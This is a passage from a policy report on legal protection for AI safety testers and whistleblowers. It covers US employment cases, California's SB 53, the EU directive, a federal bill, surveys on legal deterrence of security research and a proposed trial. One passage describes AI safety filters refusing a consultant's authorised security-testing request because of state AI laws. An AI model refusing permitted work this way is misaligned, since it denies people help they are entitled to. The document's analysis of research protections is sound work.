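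Mariani relied on a rule of the Colorado State Board of Accountancy, which forbids accountants to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or to subordinate their judgment to others. The company argued that ethical codes are too vague to tell employers what they may not do. In the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the judges disagreed but limited which rules could count:

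- The rule must serve the public, not the profession.
- It must concern more than technical matters.
- It must clearly tell the professional what to do or not do.
- A court must weigh the public interest behind it against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

The accountancy rule met this standard. The public relies on honest accounts, and the rule made clear to both Mariani and her employer what she could not do. The court's reasoning also depended heavily on the rule's official backing, though the court did not list this as a separate requirement. The state legislature had created the board, told it to write rules of conduct and made accountants who broke them liable to discipline.

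The court also interpreted refusal fairly broadly. Mariani did not have to say "I refuse", because objecting and then not doing the work was enough. The court did not decide whether an objection alone would be enough, so an AI tester who complains about a misleading safety report and then signs it could go unprotected.

### The lawyer who had to report a colleague

New York's highest court has declined to adopt the public-policy exception, leaving the matter to the legislature. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), it found another way to protect a lawyer. Wieder's firm had handled his purchase of an apartment, and according to his complaint, the colleague assigned to the purchase neglected it and lied to him. The state's disciplinary rules required Wieder to report serious dishonesty by another lawyer, but the firm indicated that it would fire him if he did. The partners eventually reported the colleague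 because Wieder insisted, but they berated him for it and dismissed him three months later.

The court let Wieder sue for breach of contract. It reasoned that a law firm and the lawyers it hires have an unspoken agreement to follow the profession's rules, since practising law is the only purpose of the job. The firm had made Wieder choose between his job and his career, because he could have lost his licence for failing to report his colleague.

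The same court has refused to extend this reasoning to other professions. In 2003 it ruled against a doctor who said *The New York Times* had fired her for protecting patients' confidentiality. In 2012 it ruled against Joseph Sullivan, a hedge fund's chief compliance officer, who said he lost his job after confronting the majority owner about improper share sales. Sullivan held four other titles at the fund, and his colleagues did not share a self-regulating profession. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, warned that compliance officers would learn to "keep their heads down".

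An AI safety researcher's position is closer to Sullivan's than to Wieder's, because a developer sells AI products and its engineers, managers and sales staff share no professional code.

### Whether a code for AI researchers would count

| Code | Public purpose | Clear duty | Official backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic oath (Pierce) | Yes | Too general | None that the court relied on | The doctor lost |
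| Accountancy board's rule (Mariani) | Yes | Do not knowingly misrepresent facts | A board created by statute | The accountant got a new trial |
| Lawyers' reporting rule (Wieder) | Yes | Report serious dishonesty by another lawyer | Courts that can suspend or disbar | The lawyer could sue for breach of contract |

None of these courts considered an AI researcher, so what follows is inferred from their reasoning. The general computing codes of the ACM and the IEEE would probably meet the public-purpose requirement. But most of their duties resemble the Hippocratic oath more than the accountancy rule, and neither association has a state regulator's powers. A researcher who relied on either code would have a weak case, though perhaps not a hopeless one in New Jersey or Colorado.

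The case would be weaker still in California, where several leading developers are based. The Colorado Supreme Court lists California among the states that look for public policy only in a constitution or statute. The California Supreme Court later relaxed this rule a little in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), which involved a quality inspector who said he lost his job after objecting when his employer shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection (the facts are in CalChamber's *Avoiding Public Policy Violations*). The court accepted federal safety regulations as a basis for the claim because they were "tethered to" a statute. A private association's code would probably fail that test, but a code that a state agency adopted under a statute might pass.

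California may already have something similar. SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A researcher who refused an order to skip a test promised in the framework could argue that the order was illegal, which is a better argument than citing an ethics code. However, the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons.

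### California's SB 53

SB 53 also added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code (California, 2025). They prohibit developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or using contracts to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a deadly loss of control over a model. A self-taught tester in that role has the same protection as one with a doctorate.

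The employee doesn't have to be right, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not protect a report to a journalist or to an outside researcher who could check the finding.

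California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An in-house tester who found that a chatbot recommended dangerous doses for children could not report this as a catastrophic risk, even if hundreds of children were likely to be hurt in separate incidents.

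It is also unclear which employees SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any violation of law, including SB 53, but not reports of dangers that are still legal.

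Contractors have neither protection unless a court decides they are really employees. The California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. This omission is serious because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

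The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and pass the reports to directors every quarter. Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports a hunch in good faith could therefore follow the company's procedure and still have no claim under the section if the company identified and dismissed them.

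SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, which matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her firing was unrelated to the objection and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding.

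The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damages from the employee's lawsuit would be a more serious deterrent.

### The EU whistleblower directive

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not, and that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

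Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it concerns a breach of the rules the directive covers. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority. They may also go public if the authorities do not act in time or if the public is in imminent danger, an option SB 53 does not give them.

If a developer in Paris told a contractor to skip adversarial testing that the AI Act requires for its most advanced model, the contractor could report this under the EU Whistleblower Directive. If the developer then ended the contract, it would have to prove that it had another reason. The directive is less useful for reporting dangerous practices that break no rule. It also works through each member state's own law, so a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer.

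### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

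The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They would need to reasonably believe they were reporting a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could tell a manager with authority to act, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation claim could get the job back with double back pay.

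Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. They object to its wording on an appropriate response because a developer could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the whistleblower had no protection. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, since states have passed more AI laws than Congress has.

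The most relevant criticism from Gitau and colleagues concerns outside evaluators, who may discover that a developer has reported only its favourable test results. Because these evaluators work for a testing organisation, often one with an unpaid partnership with the developer, they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

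Congress has closed a similar gap before. A 2002 law protected people who reported fraud at public companies, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, also includes whistleblower protection, but it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. If courts decided that the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, the federal protection might replace California employees' state protection instead of adding to it.

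| Person | SB 53 and California's general law | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester employed by the developer | Catastrophic risks and breaches of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered |
| Engineer on another team | Breaches of law only | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered |
| Independent contractor | Not covered | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Not covered | Probably covered if the developer hired the evaluator | Probably not covered |
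| Uninvited tester | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row covers the pharmacist who tests a chatbot from her own account. SB 53 would not protect her even if her hospital dismissed her for embarrassing one of its suppliers, because the law restricts only AI developers.

### What an enforceable code could add

Whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report a problem, while a professional code can also give them grounds to refuse an order. The federal bill would not protect an employee who refused to do something unlawful. California's general law does, but misleading safety work is not always illegal. Suppose a manager tells an in-house tester to leave the worst answers out of a report on a chatbot's medical advice. If no law requires the report to be complete, the order may be legal, and California's law may not protect the tester for refusing it. A code could forbid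 members to sign a safety report they know to be misleading, much as the accountancy rule does for financial reports.

A professional body could support the tester before the dispute reached a court by confirming in writing what the code requires. It could later give evidence that the tester had read the code correctly. The manager would also find it harder to replace the tester with someone more compliant if the replacement had to follow the same rule. That obstacle would exist only if the law or customers required a member's signature, so a voluntary body would help less.

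Penalties help make such a code useful to employees. Wieder's claim was stronger because he could have been disbarred for obeying the firm. A tester who risks only a letter of disapproval from an association can't say that the employer put their career in danger.

### Capture and discipline

The main objection is that employers might control the code. AI researchers do not yet have a professional body to write one, so this too is inference. Developers employ many of the people qualified to write the rules and could pay their membership fees. They would have reason to favour strict duties of confidentiality and vague duties to the public. Courts might also decline to rely on such a code, since judges in New Jersey and Colorado distinguished between rules that serve the public and rules that serve the profession.

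Employers could also use professional discipline to punish dissent. If a researcher took a suppressed result to a regulator, the developer could file a complaint with the professional body for breach of confidentiality. Even if the body cleared the researcher, the inquiry might take months and frighten colleagues. The danger would be greater if legal protection depended on membership, because expulsion would also remove that protection. The body could reduce these risks by including people from outside the industry on its disciplinary panels, exempting reports to regulators from any duty of confidentiality, and suspending an employer's complaint while a retaliation claim is open.

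A code also does little to speed up a remedy. Mariani waited more than five years after her dismissal to learn that she could have a new trial, and Wieder waited almost five to learn that he could sue. By then, an AI researcher's finding would probably concern a model no longer in use.

Legislators could provide the most useful part of a professional code without requiring anyone to join a profession. They could forbid developers to order a misleading safety evaluation, and protect any employee, contractor or outside evaluator who refused to produce one. Such a rule would have a public purpose, a clear duty and official backing, which the successful claims all had. A professional body could still publish guidance on what makes an evaluation misleading, and courts could use it as evidence.

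## Evidence on whether legal conditions deter testing and disclosure

Many security researchers fear legal action, and some drop projects or keep quiet about flaws because of it. Evidence on whether a particular condition, such as accreditation or a limit on publishing, deters researchers is much harder to find. The evidence on AI testers comes mostly from researchers' own accounts and from consultations, so nobody can reliably estimate how many tests are never run.

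### Fear of legal action among security researchers

In 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought together companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups to discuss how people report software flaws. One of the working groups ran an online survey, which the security company Rapid7 promoted in April 2016 in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys*. The survey was answered by 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States.

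NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60% of surveyed researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason for hesitating before reporting a flaw. Respondents could choose several reasons, and the 60% could include both researchers who hesitated but then reported the flaw and those who never told anyone. Most evidently did report, since 92% usually worked with the software's maker or an intermediary and only 4% usually told nobody. The working group that ran the survey concluded that fear of legal action was not "a barrier per se", but might lead researchers to depart from their usual practice.

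The group did not ask whether fear had stopped anyone from testing. It also recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, so it expected them to have some experience of disclosure already.

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) came closer to measuring deterrence. The team invited 1,369 people who had posted on mailing lists about security flaws, and 110 gave usable answers. The survey asked whether legal concerns had ever led them not to study a product, and asked the same about four other obstacles, such as a lack of time or computing equipment. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns had done so as they were for the other obstacles. One respondent had kept a flaw secret for a decade, and another had destroyed their notes. However, 31%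 of those who had feared legal action disagreed that legal concerns had ever led them not to study a product.

The most recent survey is by the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*. They advertised it as a survey about threats, so people who had been threatened had more reason to answer.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Fear of legal threats made them hesitate to report a flaw | 60% of 414 |
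| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Had feared legal action over their research | 49% of 110 |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Legal concerns had led them not to study a product | Over 38% of 110 |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Had received a legal threat | 22% of 110 |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Had been a defendant in court | 2 people |
| Doe and Whittaker | Had received a legal threat | 52% of 90 researchers |
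| Doe and Whittaker | Fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work | 44% of 112 researchers and journalists |

The rise in legal threats from 22% to 52% may only reflect differences in how the two teams recruited people. The 38% figure is the best available estimate of deterrence, but it comes from a small group who were still active enough to post about flaws. Anyone who had left the field was unlikely to be on the mailing lists.

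Doe and Whittaker found that 63% of the people who received a legal threat neither retracted nor changed their work. Some of the others had to retract or change theirs because their employer did not want to risk a lawsuit.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens to the work that people abandon. Pisaniello and colleagues describe researchers who stockpile software flaws because they are too afraid to report them. The software stays broken, and the researchers become targets for anyone who wants to buy or steal the flaws. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary of the same interviews, reports that three participants had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that deterrence can leave the public less safe than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

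### What a university affiliation changed

Gamero-Garrido's team also ran an experiment relevant to status conditions. Two professors and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, emailed 75 makers of consumer products to ask permission to look for security flaws. The team assigned the companies to the researchers at random and had them all send much the same email. If a company didn't reply, the professors and one of the independent researchers followed up with a letter to its legal department.

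Gamero-Garrido and colleagues report that the professors got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). These figures exclude 16 companies that may never have received the request and 6 with which the team broke off contact, usually because the company wanted a phone call. The gap is about the same when all 75 companies are counted, at 13 of 38 against 2 of 37. Most companies ignored the independent researchers, and all five outright refusals went to professors.

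Affiliation may not explain the whole gap. By chance, 15 of the professors' 33 companies had a published disclosure policy, compared with 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy seemed more willing to agree. With only two people in each group, personal reputation could also have mattered. Still, the gap is large, and the companies had no formal rule that testers must work at a university. A condition based on testers' conduct may therefore depend in practice on their status if the company decides whom to answer.

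All but 2 of the 15 companies that gave permission set conditions. About four-fifths of the 15 asked to hear about any flaws before publication, four wanted editorial control over the results, and two wanted a confidentiality agreement. A professor who accepted editorial control would have gained legal protection, but readers would have had less reason to believe the finding.

The experiment measured how companies behaved, so it does not show whether the independent researchers would have given up. It does provide slight evidence that affiliation creates its own pressures. Three researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies that they dealt with or that funded their projects.

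Researchers also can't count on a university to defend them. Pisaniello and colleagues found that experiences with institutions' lawyers were more often bad than good, and that people who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. A law that protected only university researchers would therefore favour people whose employers might still not defend them when a company complained.

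### AI testers

For AI, the fullest account of deterrence is still in the 2024 safe harbor proposal, which Longpre and colleagues based on informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. It describes researchers who wait for someone else to test a model first and then copy whatever that person got away with. Others choose milder subjects, such as testing a model's text when its images might be more harmful, or share a sensitive finding only with close contacts. A survey that asked only about abandoned projects would miss these behaviors.

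They give no numbers, their sample leaves out anyone already deterred, and they were arguing for a change in policy. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, so some researchers may have feared an unlikely punishment.

Later work mostly adds examples rather than measurements. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact their findings. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe planning a study in which participants would test online age checks with simple disguises and different identity cards. They had dealt with the question of unauthorised access, then found that showing the system false information might break anti-fraud laws. A promise of protection from hacking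 claims would not have solved this problem, and many attacks on AI models also involve lying to the system.

Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five leading developers in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness and specificity. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) covers 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 64% had any channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. A tester could reasonably be unsure how most of these companies would treat them, but neither study shows how testers respond to that uncertainty. *Organization Matters* (2025) does not show this either, because its 17 interviews with people in and around Chinese red-teaming concern daily work, methods and risk assessment.

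Some findings may go unreported for reasons unrelated to the law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know the reporting channels existed, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. A safe harbor would help a pharmacist who doesn't report bad dosing advice because she fears a lawsuit, but not one who can't find the right form or can't follow one written for security engineers.

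### How ten state AI bills might affect researchers

In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten state AI bills, four of which were already law. None of them penalises or protects researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* explains that the bills regulate large developers, which must typically publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

The review is mainly about people who use an AI model to test something else. Suppose a consultant has a client's written permission to test its network and asks a chatbot to help sort the results of a scan. State law requires the chatbot's developer to plan for the risk of cyberattacks, so the developer tightens the filters that block suspicious requests. The filters block the consultant's request because they have no way to detect the client's permission.

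disclose.io labels this path from the bills to the researcher as an inference, not something the bills command. It offers no figures on refusals, and it points out that developers were already blocking such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The laws would give developers another reason to keep doing so. This seems plausible, but showing it would require a count of legitimate requests that the filters refused before and after each law, and evidence that the law caused the change.

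The bills concern disasters that no authorised test would cause. Most of the enacted laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. disclose.io responds that developers have to manage the capability that could lead to such a disaster, and that it is also useful in everyday security work.

Whether a consultant's testing is covered also depends on the wording. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish between a criminal and a consultant working under contract. California and several other states refer to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A consultant who directs each step is clearly outside that definition, but one who leaves an AI agent to scan a client's network overnight may not be.

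Connecticut deals with this by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or goes beyond what the owner allowed, and that also compromises data or a system or disrupts their use. The overnight scan is therefore not a cyberattack if the client agreed to it. disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but stresses that it is not a safe harbor. The definition excludes authorised tests from the risk that developers must plan for, but a developer can still refuse the consultant's request or close the account. It also gives little protection to uninvited testers, who have no authorisation.

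### Reasons to doubt that deterrence is a serious problem

Lawsuits are a poor measure of the pressure on researchers, because a threat that works never reaches court. Only two people in the 2017 survey had ever been sued, but twelve times as many had received a legal threat. An AI developer can also close an account without threatening anyone. Still, none of these studies names an AI researcher whom a developer has sued for testing a model, which could mean that researchers overestimate the danger. If so, better legal advice might help them more than a new law would.

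Clear conditions may encourage cautious people to test and disclose. NTIA suggested that researchers valued bug bounties less for the money than for the formal process, which tells them what they may do. Some people who told Doe and Whittaker that they had never received a threat attributed this to careful efforts to coordinate disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a safe harbor written into an evaluator's contract can make the evaluator less likely to narrow the tests or soften the conclusions, and can reinforce limits on conduct by protecting only work within the agreed scope. This is a good argument for conditions that testers can meet by taking care, but a weaker one for nationality or accreditation requirements, which can be clear and still exclude careful testers.

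Some deterrence is also intentional. Developers forbid jailbreaks partly to discourage people who want to misuse the model, and a hospital would want the law to deter someone from copying 10,000 patient records just to show it could be done. The surveys count all abandoned projects together, so the 38% would include researchers who dropped reckless plans as well as those who dropped harmless and useful tests.

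### A study that could separate the effects

A randomised trial could separate the effect of particular conditions from that of a general fear of the law. In one design, a developer would build a test version of its chatbot with 20 harmless flaws, such as prompts that reveal invented customer records. Researchers would recruit security professionals, students, hobbyists and subject experts, such as pharmacists, who have never reported a flaw. They would describe the project as a study of AI testing, without mentioning legal threats, and randomly assign each person one of four sets of terms.

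| Group | Terms | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's ordinary terms, with no promise to testers | The starting point |
| B | No lawsuit or suspension for anyone who limits harm and reports flaws privately | Against A, the effect of a promise based on conduct |
| C | The same promise, but only for people with a university post or accreditation | Against B, the effect of a status condition |
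| D | The same promise as B, but testers may publish only with the developer's permission | Against B, the effect of control over publication |

The researchers would record who started testing and use the chatbot's logs to see which flaws each person found. Comparing the logs with the reports would reveal flaws that people found but didn't report, which surveys can measure only through self-reports. The logs would also show who copied more invented records than they needed, so the researchers could tell whether a condition prevented careless testing in particular or testing in general. Everyone would get the same reporting form and address so that confusion about where to report wouldn't affect the comparison.

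The developer would have to commit in advance, through an independent trustee, not to act against any participant. Group A would learn of this only afterwards, so an ethics committee would need to approve the temporary deception. The trial would also need far more people than the earlier surveys. If 40% of group B started testing, each group would need about 360 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%.

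The trial could not measure fear of prosecutors, and participants might trust a developer more because it had agreed to take part. Researchers could check the results against real programmes by comparing reports before and after companies adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor, with companies that have not yet adopted it as a control. This would isolate the effect of legal protection better than Belgium's notification figures do, but a company might raise its bounties in the same month it adopts the safe harbor, which could also affect reporting.
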